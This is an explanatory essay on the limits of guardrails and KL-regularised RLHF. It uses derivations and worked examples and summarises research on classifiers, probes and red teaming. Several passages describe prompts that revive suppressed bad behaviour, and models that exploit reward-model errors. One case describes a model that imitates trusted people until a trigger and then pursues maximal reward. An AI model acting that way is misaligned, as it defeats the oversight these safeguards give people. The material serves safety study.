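# Can one guardrail block all disallowed output from a KL-regularised language model?

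## What would it mean for a guardrail to block everything?

A guardrail sits between a language model and its users and blocks text that a policy forbids. Companies put guardrails around models that have already been trained to behave well, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from an earlier version of the model. Can a single guardrail block all the forbidden output that such a model could still produce?

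Whether one guardrail can block everything depends on the rule it enforces, who chooses the prompts, and whether violations must be impossible or only rare. If a program can check the rule, such as a ban on certain phrases, one guardrail can stop every violation without blocking allowed output. If the rule concerns what a text means or what harm it could do, one guardrail can make forbidden output rare in everyday use, but nobody can guarantee in general that it will stop all of it. The guardrail is least dependable when someone is searching for prompts that get past it.

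### The model and its training

Given a prompt $x$, a language model assigns a probability $\pi(y \mid x)$ to every possible output $y$. A reply is one draw from that distribution, so the same prompt can produce different text each time. The model computes a probability for each possible next token (a word or piece of a word) given everything before it, and the probability of a whole output is the product of its tokens' probabilities. For example, an output of ten tokens, each with probability 0.5, has a probability of about one in a thousand.

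Disallowed content is any output that a stated policy forbids, and a model's disallowed mass on a prompt is the total probability it gives to that content. The model's support is the set of outputs with a probability above zero. The model can produce disallowed content if its support includes any. How often it does so depends on the size of the disallowed mass and on how often people send prompts that raise it.

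The probabilities first come from pretraining, in which developers adjust the model to make a vast body of existing text as likely as possible. A pretrained model continues text but does not reliably answer questions. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives an example using the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Llama 3.1 405B Base, a pretrained model from Meta, continued with George W. Bush's name, followed by fragments of web text about an executive order, plant breeders' rights and the calendar for 2009. Tülu 3 405B, which had undergone further training, gave Bush's name and the dates of his two terms, then stopped.

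Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a pretrained model further, in stages. Developers first fine-tune the model on examples of instructions with good answers, about 10,000 for InstructGPT, OpenAI's forerunner of ChatGPT. A frozen copy of the fine-tuned model usually serves as the reference model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, the baseline for measuring how far later training moves the model. People then compare pairs of outputs to the same prompt and choose the better one. A reward model, typically a language model with a final scoring layer, learns to predict those choices by giving each output $y$ to a prompt $x$ a score $r(x,y)$. In the standard version, only the gap between two scores matters. A gap of 1 corresponds to a 73% chance that a person prefers the higher-scoring output, and a gap of 3 to a 95% chance. In the last stage, the fine-tuned model generates outputs, the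 reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely.

The reward model is only a stand-in for what people want. If training maximises the learned reward and nothing else, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes, the model may exploit the reward model's errors. Lambert gives two examples: wordy, confident answers that score well without helping anyone, and repetition of rare tokens that happen to push the score up. So developers subtract a penalty for leaving the reference model and maximise

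$$\mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}),$$

where the first term is the average reward over the model's own outputs and $\beta$ is the weight of the penalty. A larger $\beta$ keeps the tuned model closer to the reference. This is KL-regularised fine-tuning, and its exact optimum multiplies each output's reference probability by $\exp(r/\beta)$ and rescales the results to sum to one.

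The penalty limits how far a faulty reward can move the model but does not correct the reward, as *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) emphasises. In the September 2026 edition of his book, Lambert reports that most RLHF implementations include the penalty, but that many of the longer runs that train models to reason have dropped it, in part because their rewards were less prone to this kind of exploitation. Any bound that relies on the penalty does not apply to those models.

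### Measuring drift from the reference

KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler) is the average log-ratio of two models' probabilities:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\,\ln\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}.$$

To estimate it, one draws outputs from the tuned model, takes the logarithm of how much likelier each is under the tuned model than under the reference, and averages. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. Suppose that a prompt has only two possible outputs, one permitted and one disallowed. The reference model gives them 0.90 and 0.10, and the tuned model gives them 0.99 and 0.01. The divergence is

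$$0.99\,\ln\frac{0.99}{0.90} + 0.01\,\ln\frac{0.01}{0.10} \approx 0.094 - 0.023 = 0.071 \text{ nats}.$$

The order of the two models matters, as a few more values for the same reference model show.

| Tuned model's probability of the disallowed output | KL(π‖π_ref), the training penalty | KL(π_ref‖π), the opposite order |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.511 | 0.368 |
| 0.10 (unchanged) | 0 | 0 |
| 0.01 | 0.071 | 0.144 |
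| 0 | 0.105 | infinite |

Dropping the disallowed output altogether adds about a tenth of a nat to the KL penalty used in training. If the KL divergence were taken in the opposite order, the penalty would be infinite. *ARMOR* (2026) states that, in general, the training penalty applies when a model produces output that is unlikely under the reference model, not when it abandons output that the reference would have produced. The penalty alone therefore does not stop a model from giving up disallowed content completely, though training may not take it that far. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that the penalty does become infinite if the tuned model gives any probability to an output that has exactly zero probability under the reference.

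### Kinds of guardrail and where they sit

Most closed models that companies serve over the internet have a built-in safety mechanism, such as input and output filters, according to *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (François, Péran and colleagues, 2025). The simplest filter is a rule list, which blocks any text that contains a banned phrase or pattern. It can check input or output and is fast, but a plain list of words doesn't account for context.

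A prompt classifier is a trained model that reads the request before the language model does, so it has to decide whether to block the request without seeing the reply. *NeuroFilter* (2026) claims that the main advantage of filters in this position is that they can reject a request before the system uses any computing power on a reply.

An output classifier reads the answer. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes one that Anthropic built, alongside a prompt classifier, to keep its Claude models from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. After every token, it estimates how likely the complete output is to be harmful, and the system cuts the reply off once that estimate passes a threshold. The user keeps whatever arrived before the cut. Some answers look harmless without the question, so the later version, described in *Constitutional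 Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), uses an exchange classifier that reads the prompt and answer together. Developers can also instruct a second general-purpose language model to accept or reject the answer.

A probe uses a language model's activations rather than its text. Activations are the long lists of numbers that the model's layers produce as it runs. A linear probe multiplies each number by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability of harm. This takes very little extra computation, because the model has already produced the activations. The hope, according to *GAVEL* (2026), is to detect a restricted concept whatever words express it. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) judges such monitors harder to get around than text filters in many cases, provided they have been calibrated and validated.

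Real systems combine these parts, and how they are connected affects what counts as one guardrail. In Cunningham and colleagues' final design, a probe screens every exchange and sends only the suspicious ones to a stronger second stage, which combines a probe with a classifier. This saves a great deal of computing. An exchange that the first stage clears never reaches the second, so the system does not get two chances to catch the same text and behaves like a single guardrail for the purpose of counting misses.

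### Two kinds of error

A guardrail's miss rate is the share of disallowed outputs that it passes, and its false-block rate is the share of permitted outputs that it blocks. If 100 of 10,000 outputs are disallowed, a guardrail that passes 5 of them and blocks 99 of the 9,900 permitted outputs has a miss rate of 5% and a false-block rate of 1%. It blocks more permitted outputs (99) than disallowed ones (95) because permitted outputs are much more common.

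An exact guardrail has both rates at zero. Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026), in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, call a guard sound if it blocks every forbidden output and permissive if it passes every permitted one. Achieving only one of these is easy, since a guard that blocks everything is sound. The question worth examining is therefore whether a guardrail can block all disallowed output and still pass the useful output that people run the model for.

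Developers are tempted towards the trivial solution of blocking everything. Sharma and colleagues ran more than 3,000 estimated hours of red teaming (paid attempts to break the safeguards) on a prototype that put robustness first and refused far more than later versions. Their deployable version, which covered chemical weapons, added 0.38 percentage points to the refusal rate on production traffic, or about 3,800 refusals per million exchanges. Amer and colleagues suggest that over-blocking could itself be dangerous, because the withheld text may include a warning or a remedy, but they do not claim to have observed this.

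Kumar, Birur and colleagues (2025) argue in *No Free Lunch With Guardrails* that any attempt to lower the miss rate must reduce usefulness or usability. (They work for a guardrail vendor whose product is among those they test.) For a single classifier with one adjustable threshold, this follows almost directly, because lowering the threshold blocks more allowed output along with more disallowed output. But a better classifier can improve on both measures. Cunningham and colleagues report that their new system flagged 0.05% of production traffic, down from the earlier 0.38%, and also held up better under red teaming than the other systems they evaluated.

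### Four readings of "fully block"

Let $m(x)$ be the probability that prompt $x$ leads to a disallowed output that the guardrail then passes. "The guardrail fully blocks disallowed content" can mean any of four things, each with the unstated condition that the false-block rate stays tolerable.

1. Zero on every prompt: $m(x) = 0$ for every prompt that anyone could send.
2. A small error on ordinary traffic: the average of $m(x)$, over the prompts that users really send, stays below some small number $\varepsilon$.
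3. A small error against a searcher: $m(x)$ stays below $\varepsilon$ even on the worst prompt that a person can find with a given amount of skill, time and computing.
4. A stated rate with a statistical guarantee: testing supports the claim that the average of $m(x)$ is below $\varepsilon$, with a stated confidence, for prompts from a stated source.

The first reading is the strictest. An exact guardrail would satisfy it, but for some policies no exact guardrail exists, because no algorithm can tell disallowed output from permitted output in every case. A model that assigns zero probability to disallowed output on every prompt would also satisfy it, without a guardrail.

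Readings 2 and 3 differ because an average can hide failures on rare prompts. An average failure rate of one in a million is compatible with a prompt that produces disallowed output every time, as long as hardly anyone sends it. Amer and colleagues show that if a share $\alpha$ of uses comes from an adversary who succeeds with probability $\sigma$, and each success does harm of at least $\lambda$, then the expected harm per use is at least $\alpha\sigma\lambda$, however well the guardrail works for everyone else. If one use in 10,000 is adversarial and half of those succeed, adversaries cause 50 failures per million uses.

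Cunningham and colleagues report two kinds of result for the same system. The 0.05% figure counts what the system flagged in ordinary traffic, so it doesn't measure what it missed. In more than 1,700 hours of red teaming, no attack drew out answers to all eight target questions in detail comparable to an undefended model's. This second result is evidence about reading 3, but with a generous tolerance, because an attack that got only some of the answers would not count as a defeat. No one met the corresponding standard in the earlier tests by Sharma and colleagues either, but participants did extract some harmful information.

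Reading 4 gives a claim that someone can check. Amer and colleagues recommend it for any rule that depends on meaning or effect. They would replace "the system never outputs this" with a tolerated error rate, the pattern of use it covers and the adversary it assumes. For example, if a tester draws 3,000 prompts at random from ordinary traffic and no disallowed output gets through on any of them, the true rate on that traffic is below about 0.1% with 95% confidence. This bound holds only for prompts from the same source, so it doesn't cover prompts chosen by someone looking for failures.

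## How far can KL-regularised training move a model from its reference?

Training with a KL penalty can make disallowed output extremely rare, but it does not reduce its probability to zero, even at the exact optimum of the training objective. As long as rewards are finite and $\beta$ is above zero, the trained model can still produce anything the reference model could.

### Deriving the optimum

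Fix one prompt and leave it out of the notation. Training has to choose a probability $\pi(y)$ for every output $y$ so as to maximise

$$J(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y) - \beta \sum_y \pi(y)\ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)},$$

under the condition that the probabilities sum to one. *From Approximation to Emergence* solves this with a Lagrange multiplier, an extra unknown $\lambda$ that enforces the condition. Adding $\lambda\left(\sum_y \pi(y) - 1\right)$ to the objective and setting the derivative with respect to each $\pi(y)$ to zero gives

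$$r(y) - \beta\left(\ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} + 1\right) + \lambda = 0.$$

Only the reward and the log-ratio differ from one output to another, so rearranging leaves

$$\ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} = \frac{r(y)}{\beta} + \text{constant}.$$

Taking exponentials, choosing the constant so that the probabilities sum to one, and putting the prompt back gives the optimum:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)}{Z(x)}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_{y'} \pi_{\text{ref}}(y' \mid x)\,\exp(r(x,y')/\beta).$$

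This operation is exponential tilting. To check that it really gives the maximum, solve the formula for $r$ and substitute the result into the objective, which becomes

$$J(\pi) = \beta \ln Z - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*).$$

KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are the same, so every other $\pi$ does worse than $\pi^*$.

Adding the same constant to every reward doesn't change the trained policy, because $Z$ absorbs it. Two outputs with equal rewards keep their relative probabilities from the reference. In this sense KL-regularised training "preserves the base policy" while tilting it, as *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) puts it. As $\beta$ shrinks towards zero, probability concentrates on the highest-scoring outputs.

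Without the KL penalty, the optimal model would put all its probability on the single highest-scoring text, even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) call this distribution collapse in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*. A collapsed model would produce no disallowed output if its one text was permitted, but it would give everyone the same answer.

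### Tilting as Bayesian updating

Korbak and colleagues read the formula as Bayes' rule. The reference model is the prior, a starting distribution over texts. The factor $\exp(r/\beta)$ is the evidence, and the tuned model is the posterior, the distribution after accounting for the evidence. In one of their examples, the reward is the logarithm of the probability that a text is inoffensive. With $\beta = 1$, the factor equals that probability, so a text with a 1% chance of being inoffensive keeps 1% of its original weight before rescaling. The tuned model is then the reference model conditioned on the text being inoffensive.

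On this reading, tilting multiplies each output's prior probability by a positive number, because the evidence has finite strength. The tilted model can therefore produce exactly the same outputs as the reference.

Giving disallowed text a probability of exactly zero requires a different target distribution. For a rule such as "never produce a curse word", Korbak and colleagues multiply the reference probability of every text that contains a curse by 0 and of every other text by 1, then rescale the results to sum to 1. This is equivalent to a reward of minus infinity for cursing. A filter that discards any sample from the reference model that contains a curse and draws again would give the same distribution.

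### Limits on each output's probability

Suppose that all rewards on a prompt lie between $a$ and $a + R$. The factor $\exp(r/\beta)$ then lies between $\exp(a/\beta)$ and $\exp((a+R)/\beta)$. So does $Z$, because it is a weighted average of those factors. Dividing one by the other gives

$$\exp(-R/\beta) \;\le\; \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} \;\le\; \exp(R/\beta).$$

Training can raise or lower an output's probability by at most a factor of $\exp(R/\beta)$, so the set of outputs with nonzero probability never changes. The KL divergence is an average of log-ratios, none of which exceeds $R/\beta$, so it is at most $R/\beta$ nats.

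Theoretical work often assumes a bounded reward. *Theoretical Analysis of KL-regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* (2025), for example, takes rewards to lie between zero and a fixed maximum. Reward models in practice may have no built-in ceiling, but if outputs have a maximum length, there are finitely many of them, so a finite $R$ exists for each prompt, though it may be too large to be of much use. With $R/\beta = 100$, the lower limit on an output's probability is about $4 \times 10^{-44}$ times its reference probability. An output at that limit would still be in the support but would practically never be sampled.

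### A worked example

Let $p$ be the reference model's disallowed mass on a prompt, and suppose that every permitted output scores exactly $\Delta$ higher than every disallowed one. Tilting then multiplies the odds of disallowed output by $\exp(-\Delta/\beta)$, and the tuned model's disallowed mass is

$$q = \frac{p}{p + (1-p)\exp(\Delta/\beta)}.$$

If $p = 0.3$ and $\Delta/\beta = 10$, then $q$ is about 0.00002, or one output in 51,000, because $\exp(10)$ is about 22,026. With $\beta = 0.1$, this requires a reward gap $\Delta$ of only 1, at which the standard reward model predicts that people prefer the permitted output 73% of the time.

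A user who sends this prompt once will almost certainly get a permitted answer. But over 100,000 independent draws, the chance of at least one disallowed output is $1 - (1-q)^{100{,}000}$, or about 86%, and the expected number is about two. The table shows how quickly the result changes with the reward gap when $p = 0.3$.

| Δ/β | Disallowed mass after tuning | Chance of at least one in 100,000 draws | KL(π‖π_ref), in nats |
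|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (reference model) | 0.3 | nearly 100% | 0 |
| 1 | 0.136 | nearly 100% | 0.0741 |
| 5 | 0.0029 | nearly 100% | 0.3394 |
| 10 | 0.00002 | 86% | 0.3565 |
| 20 | 0.0000000009 | 0.009% | 0.3567 |
| Complete removal | 0 | 0 | 0.3567 |

### What complete removal costs

As the earlier example with two outputs showed, a model can lose all its disallowed output and still stay close to the reference. In the last two rows of the table, complete removal moves the model no further from the reference, to four decimal places, than near-complete removal.

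If the reference model produces disallowed output with probability $p$, setting that probability to zero and dividing every other probability by $1 - p$ gives a model that never produces it. Every output the new model can produce has the same log-ratio to the reference, $-\ln(1-p)$, so this is also the new model's KL divergence from the reference. No model that never produces disallowed output has a smaller divergence. The divergence is 0.36 nats for $p = 0.3$ and only 6.9 nats for $p = 0.999$, where the reference model almost always produces disallowed output.

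A hard limit on KL divergence therefore forces some disallowed output to remain only if the limit is below $-\ln(1-p)$. With $p = 0.3$, training can reduce the probability of disallowed output to about 0.11 under a limit of 0.1 nats, and to zero under a limit of 0.36 nats.

The optimum $\pi^*$ retains some disallowed mass for another reason. In the worked example with $\Delta/\beta = 10$, removing the last of that mass would add $0.000195\beta$ to the average reward but $0.000214\beta$ to the penalty, so the objective would fall slightly. As the disallowed mass approaches zero, the total penalty stays finite, but the penalty for each further unit of probability removed grows without limit. A larger reward gap therefore leaves a smaller residue, but no finite gap eliminates it while $\beta$ is above zero.

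Complete removal is infinitely costly only under the opposite order, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, \pi)$, which the literature usually calls the forward KL (the order used in training is the reverse KL). *Theoretical Analysis of KL-regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* gives the optimum for the forward penalty, which in the notation used here is

$$\pi(y) = \frac{\beta\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}{c - r(y)},$$

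where the constant $c$ makes the probabilities sum to one. Low-scoring outputs now lose probability in inverse proportion to their distance from $c$, which is a much slower decline than an exponential. The worked example, with the same $p$, $\Delta$ and $\beta$, leaves a disallowed mass of 2.8%, more than 1,400 times as much as under the usual penalty.

### How much a safe reference protects

The penalty can also protect. Suppose that the reference model almost never produces disallowed output on a prompt. Could training make it common?

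Let the tuned model's KL divergence on the prompt be at most $K$. Sorting the outputs into just two groups, disallowed and permitted, can only lower the divergence, so

$$q\ln\frac{q}{p} + (1-q)\ln\frac{1-q}{1-p} \le K.$$

The terms $q\ln q + (1-q)\ln(1-q)$ add up to at least $-\ln 2$, and $-(1-q)\ln(1-p)$ is never negative. What remains is $q\ln(1/p) - \ln 2 \le K$, or

$$q \le \frac{K + \ln 2}{\ln(1/p)}.$$

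This is weak protection, because the bound depends on $p$ only through its logarithm. If the reference produces disallowed output once in a billion draws and $K$ is 1 nat, the bound allows a disallowed mass of 8.2%. Solving the two-group inequality exactly lowers that to 5.9%, or about one output in 17. The rate can rise this much because KL divergence is an average, so a model can stay close to its reference on 94% of draws and depart far from it on the rest.

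A ceiling on every probability ratio protects much better. If training reaches the tilted optimum and $R/\beta = 10$, the probability of the same one-in-a-billion event can rise to at most 22 in a million. A KL limit alone gives no useful ceiling on these ratios. *Theoretical Analysis of KL-regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* has to add one as a separate assumption for all models within a given divergence of the reference.

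Quantilizers have such a ceiling by design. Jessica Taylor developed them at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) as an alternative to agents that maximise a score, and MIRI announced the idea in *New paper* (2015). As an example, the announcement describes a maximiser that tries to make money on the stock market without regard for whether it causes a crash. A quantilizer instead ranks the reference model's outputs by score and samples only from the top share $s$, keeping their relative probabilities.

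Keeping only the top-scoring fraction $s$ of the reference model's outputs makes each kept output $1/s$ times as likely as before. If the reference produces disallowed output with probability $p$, the new probability is at most $p/s$, however wrong the scores are. The divergence from the reference is $\ln(1/s)$. Sampling from the top 1% therefore gives a divergence of 4.6 nats and raises the probability of a one-in-a-billion output to at most one in ten million. A model with the same divergence but no limit on how much more likely an output can become could produce that output about 25% of the time.

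Unlike tilting, quantilizing changes the support. If $p = 0.3$ and the score correctly ranks all disallowed outputs last, sampling from the top 70% removes them completely, with the KL divergence of 0.36 nats calculated earlier. But if the score ranks disallowed outputs highly, they may make up much of the top 70%. *When to use quantilization* argues that the method is best when some fairly common actions do much better than plain imitation, and that imitation is usually better otherwise.

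Vyas, Kakade and Barak (2023), in *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models*, use the same kind of bound to limit copying. For each copyrighted work, they compare the deployed model with a safe model trained without access to that work. The deployed model is $k$-near access-free if, on every prompt and for every such work, it diverges from the safe model by at most $k$ bits (one bit is 0.69 nats). If the divergence is the largest log-ratio over all outputs, the deployed model's chance of copying is at most $2^k$ times the safe model's, or 1,024 times for ten bits. A safe model could usually reproduce a long work only by accident, and the probability of that falls exponentially with the work's length, so the risk is small even when multiplied by 1,024.

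For the ordinary, averaged KL divergence, Vyas and colleagues must also assume that the log-ratio is rarely far from its average. The one-in-17 model above violates this assumption because its log-ratio is usually near zero but occasionally about 18 nats.

*Blameless Users in a Clean Room* (2025) proves that a model can satisfy near access-freeness and still enable verbatim copying. The guarantee covers a single prompt written independently of the training data, but not many prompts together or a prompt built from a work's ideas, which copyright does not protect. A KL limit on each prompt likewise does not stop someone from collecting small leaks over many prompts. A comparably safe reference for disallowed content in general is also harder to obtain, because training a model without one novel is much easier than training one without everything a policy forbids.

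### When the reward is wrong

The worked example assumed that permitted outputs score higher. If the reward model mistakenly scores disallowed outputs higher, tilting amplifies them by the same factor. For example, if the reference produces disallowed output once in 1,000 draws and the reward model scores it $10\beta$ higher than permitted output, the tuned model produces it 96% of the time.

In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) ask whether keeping the KL divergence small limits the damage from such errors. Goodhart's law is that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. They treat the learned reward as true utility plus an error. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of a value above $t$ shrinks more slowly than any decaying exponential in $t$. If the error makes the reference model's rewards heavy-tailed, then for any target average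 reward, some model reaches it with a KL divergence from the reference arbitrarily close to zero.

Their proof constructs such a model by raising the probability of a reward above a high threshold $t$ to $c/t$. This adds at least about $c$ to the average reward, while the divergence shrinks towards zero as $t$ grows. For example, if the reference model's chance of a reward above $t$ is $t^{-3}$, raising the chance of a reward above one million from $10^{-18}$ to one in 10,000 adds more than 100 to the average reward, with a divergence of only 0.003 nats.

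Of every 10,000 outputs, 9,999 are still distributed as they were under the reference. The measured reward would rise sharply while the disallowed mass stayed close to $p$. For rewards like these, $Z$ is infinite at every $\beta$, so the tilted optimum does not exist.

The result is much better when errors are light-tailed and independent of true utility. If utility has no upper limit, the optimum's true utility then grows without bound as $\beta$ falls towards zero. A bounded reward also prevents the catastrophic case, but Kwa and colleagues warn that a cap can distort the objective. For instance, a stock-trading agent with capped rewards would have no reason to prefer a huge loss to an even larger one.

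Tests of open reward models found no clear sign of heavy tails. When Starling 7B-alpha scored 16,000 texts from Llama 7B-chat, the rewards looked roughly normal, and so light-tailed. Producing the best token sequence found in a search for unusually high rewards 1% of the time would raise the KL divergence by 13.35 nats and the average reward by only about 0.02. These results are reassuring about this particular failure in these models, but the search covered a tiny part of the possible sequences.

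The assumption that error and utility are independent looks more doubtful. In earlier experiments with small reward models, optimising the learned reward too far lowered true quality, and Kwa and colleagues think this happened because error and utility are dependent. They conclude that the KL penalty alone cannot explain how well RLHF has worked.

### When the reference only imitates

Every protective bound above depends on the reference assigning low probability to disallowed output. Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that a reference trained to imitate trustworthy people may not meet this condition in unfamiliar situations.

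Part of the problem is that KL divergence depends on the order in which two distributions are compared. Imitation training penalises a reference model for giving too little probability to what people do, and much less for giving some probability to what they never do. Suppose that trusted people never take a certain action, and the reference takes it 1% of the time but otherwise matches them. The KL divergence of the people from the reference is then only 0.01 nats. A tuned model identical to the reference has zero divergence from the reference but infinite divergence from the people.

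Cohen and colleagues prove a stronger result for an idealised reference, a Bayesian predictor that assigns a weight to every computable hypothesis about the people it imitates, with more weight for shorter programs. One hypothesis is that these people behave normally, and another is that they behave normally until some event happens for the first time and then pursue maximum reward. Both hypotheses make the same predictions until the event happens, so no amount of data from before the event can separate them. The second has less weight only because its program is longer.

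If the extra instructions take 100 bits, the second hypothesis keeps at least $2^{-100}$ of the first one's weight. A tuned model could then imitate people until the event and pursue near-maximal reward afterwards, with a total KL divergence from the reference of at most about 69 nats, or about 0.00007 nats per token over a million tokens. More training data hardly helps, because simple events that have never happened before run out extremely slowly.

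The theorem concerns a predictor that no computer can run exactly. It is alarming only if near-maximal reward is harmful and the tuned model is capable enough to achieve it. Cohen and colleagues say that current systems are too weak to show the failure in full. However, they fine-tuned a language model with a KL penalty for diverging from Mixtral 8x7B, an open pretrained model, and found that it exploited the reference model's tendency not to assign very low probability to simple behaviour. They describe the results as bad but not catastrophic.

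They don't blame KL divergence itself, and show that a limit on total variation distance, another common measure of difference, would fail even with a perfect imitation of the trusted people. They propose changing the reference to an imitator that asks for help when it is uncertain. In theory this avoids the problem, but computing the imitator exactly requires too much computation, and they had no way to test the proposal.

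### From the optimum to a trained model

Developers do not compute $\pi^*$, because that would mean scoring every possible output. As *From Approximation to Emergence* explains, they usually approach it in small steps from sampled outputs, often with an algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO). A model $\pi$ falls short of the optimal objective value by $\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$, which follows from the identity used to check the derivation. *Provable Benefits of Regularization* (2026) proves a version for sequential decisions, in which the divergences at each step add up.

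A model can have a small shortfall without having a small disallowed mass. In the worked example, the reference starts $2.64\beta$ below the optimum. A model within $0.1\beta$ of the optimum has closed 96% of that gap, but it could still produce disallowed output 1.7% of the time, nearly 900 times as often as the optimum would. Sampling makes the last part of the gap hard to close. Once only one output in 10,000 is disallowed, a batch of 1,000 samples has less than a 10% chance of containing any, so most batches contain no direct example to penalise.

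Korbak and colleagues distinguish a badly chosen target distribution from a bad approximation to a good one, and note that the network may be unable to represent the target. Even when training lowers the probability of disallowed output, the change may be concentrated in the first few tokens of an output.

The objective also averages over the training prompts. The tilting formula gives the best possible distribution for each of those prompts separately, but a real network uses the same weights for every prompt, including new ones. On a prompt unlike any in training, neither the reward nor the penalty has directly shaped the model's answer, so the formula does not determine the probability of disallowed output.

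## Does some disallowed content always survive the training?

Some disallowed content always survives training in the literal sense, because a standard language model computes its next-token probabilities with a softmax, whose values are always above zero. Every possible text therefore keeps some probability. Developers can set the probabilities of the least likely tokens to zero when they sample, but this removes permitted and disallowed text alike, and it keeps any disallowed token that the prompt has made likely.

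It is harder to determine whether some prompt can make the surviving content likely again. Two theorems imply that one can, under assumptions that nobody has confirmed for a real model. Experiments also suggest this, because they show that safety training has mostly changed how answers begin.

### How a prompt can revive a rare behaviour

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, introduce a framework called Behavior Expectation Bounds. They write the model's distribution over texts as a mixture,

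$$P = w\,P_- + (1-w)\,P_+,$$

where $P_-$ is an ill-behaved component, $P_+$ is a well-behaved one, and $w$ is the weight of the ill-behaved component before the model has read anything. Every sentence has a behaviour score from −1 (very bad) to +1 (very good). The ill-behaved component's average score must stay at or below some negative number $\gamma$, whatever text comes first.

A prompt $s$ changes the weights by Bayes' rule. The odds of the ill-behaved component become

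$$\frac{w}{1-w} \times \frac{P_-(s)}{P_+(s)}.$$

The user's prompt acts as evidence about which component the text comes from. If the prompt is much more typical of the ill-behaved component, the model continues as that component would. The trained model is the prior here, whereas in Korbak and colleagues' account of training, the prior was the reference model and the evidence was the reward.

Suppose $w$ is one in a billion and each sentence of a prompt is $e^5$ (about 148) times as likely under the ill-behaved component. After three sentences that component's weight is 0.3%, after four it is 33%, and after five it is 99%.

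The theorem requires the two components to stay distinguishable. On text drawn from the ill-behaved component, the average log-ratio for the next sentence must remain above some $d$ nats, however long the text already is. Then, for any margin $\eta$, some prompt of at most

$$\frac{1}{d}\left(\ln\frac{1}{w} + \ln\frac{1}{\eta} + \ln 4\right)$$

sentences brings the whole model's average score below $\gamma + \eta$.

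The length depends on $w$ only through its logarithm. With $d = 5$ and $\eta = 0.1$, a weight of one in a billion gives a length of 4.9 sentences. Making the behaviour another billion times rarer adds only 4.1 more. In the earlier worked example, a reward gap of $10\beta$ cut the odds of disallowed output by a factor of 22,026. If training cut $w$ by the same factor, the bound would grow by two sentences.

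Common safety measures also raise the bound but don't remove it. A safety instruction placed before the user's text adds sentences in proportion to its length. In a conversation, the model's well-behaved replies shift weight back towards the good component, so the user needs more text in total. Drawing $n$ answers and keeping the best-behaved one adds $\ln(n)/d$ sentences, which is 1.4 for a thousand answers at $d = 5$.

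Wolf and colleagues note that a limit on prompt length could in theory act as a guardrail. Such a limit would be hard to rely on, because their formula gives a length sufficient to elicit disallowed output, and a shorter prompt may also do so.

### Do real models fit the mixture?

Any distribution can be split into two parts, so the mixture alone is a very weak assumption. The demanding conditions are that the ill-behaved part stays ill-behaved after every possible text and stays easy to distinguish from the rest. A model that reliably refused after any long run of bad text would have no such component, so the theorem would not apply to it. It also does not apply if $w$ is exactly zero.

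Nobody can extract the components from a trained network, so Wolf and colleagues used a stand-in. They fine-tuned a copy of Llama 2 13B Chat, a Meta model from 2023, to display a bad behaviour, such as being disagreeable. As prompts typical of the copy grew longer, the original model's distribution approached the copy's. The original model's behaviour deteriorated after about three sentences, as the fitted formula predicted.

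This is good evidence for the updating mechanism, though the model tested is now old. It does not confirm the mixture assumption, because the copy was never part of the original model. The experiments were also about attitudes rather than dangerous knowledge, and a model can adopt a tone more easily than it can supply facts it never learned.

One of their measurements suggests that safety training may make a behaviour rarer but also easier for a prompt to single out. Their estimate of $d$ was about five times as large for the chat model as for the pretrained model. If $w$ falls from one in a thousand to one in a billion while $d$ rises from 1 to 5, the sufficient prompt length shrinks from 10.6 sentences to 4.9. They leave this effect of training as a conjecture.

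### A bound on leading an aligned model astray

In *Mission Impossible*, Su, Kempe and Ullrich (2024) separate a prompt's subject from its wording. They first prove that a pretrained model that matches its training data well overall must also match it fairly well on harmful prompts. For example, suppose the model's average error, including a statistical allowance for unseen prompts, is 0.01 in total variation distance, and 5% of prompts are harmful. The average error on the harmful prompts is then at most 0.01/0.05, or 0.2. If 90% of real-world responses to those prompts would be harmful, the model produces harmful text at least 70% of the time.

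Their main theorem concerns the model after safety training. Fix a harmful subject and suppose that $n$ answers are possible, some of them harmful. Each way of dividing probability among the $n$ answers is a point in a geometric space, and the harmful zone contains every point that gives harmful answers a total probability above a small threshold. An adversary who rewords the request can move the model's point a limited distance towards that zone. The adversary succeeds with probability at least

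$$1 - G\,\bigl(1 - \Phi(a)\bigr).$$

Here $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, and $a$ grows with the number of harmful answers and the distance the adversary can cover. $G$ measures how densely training places models in the part of the safe zone the adversary cannot reach, relative to an even spread over the whole space.

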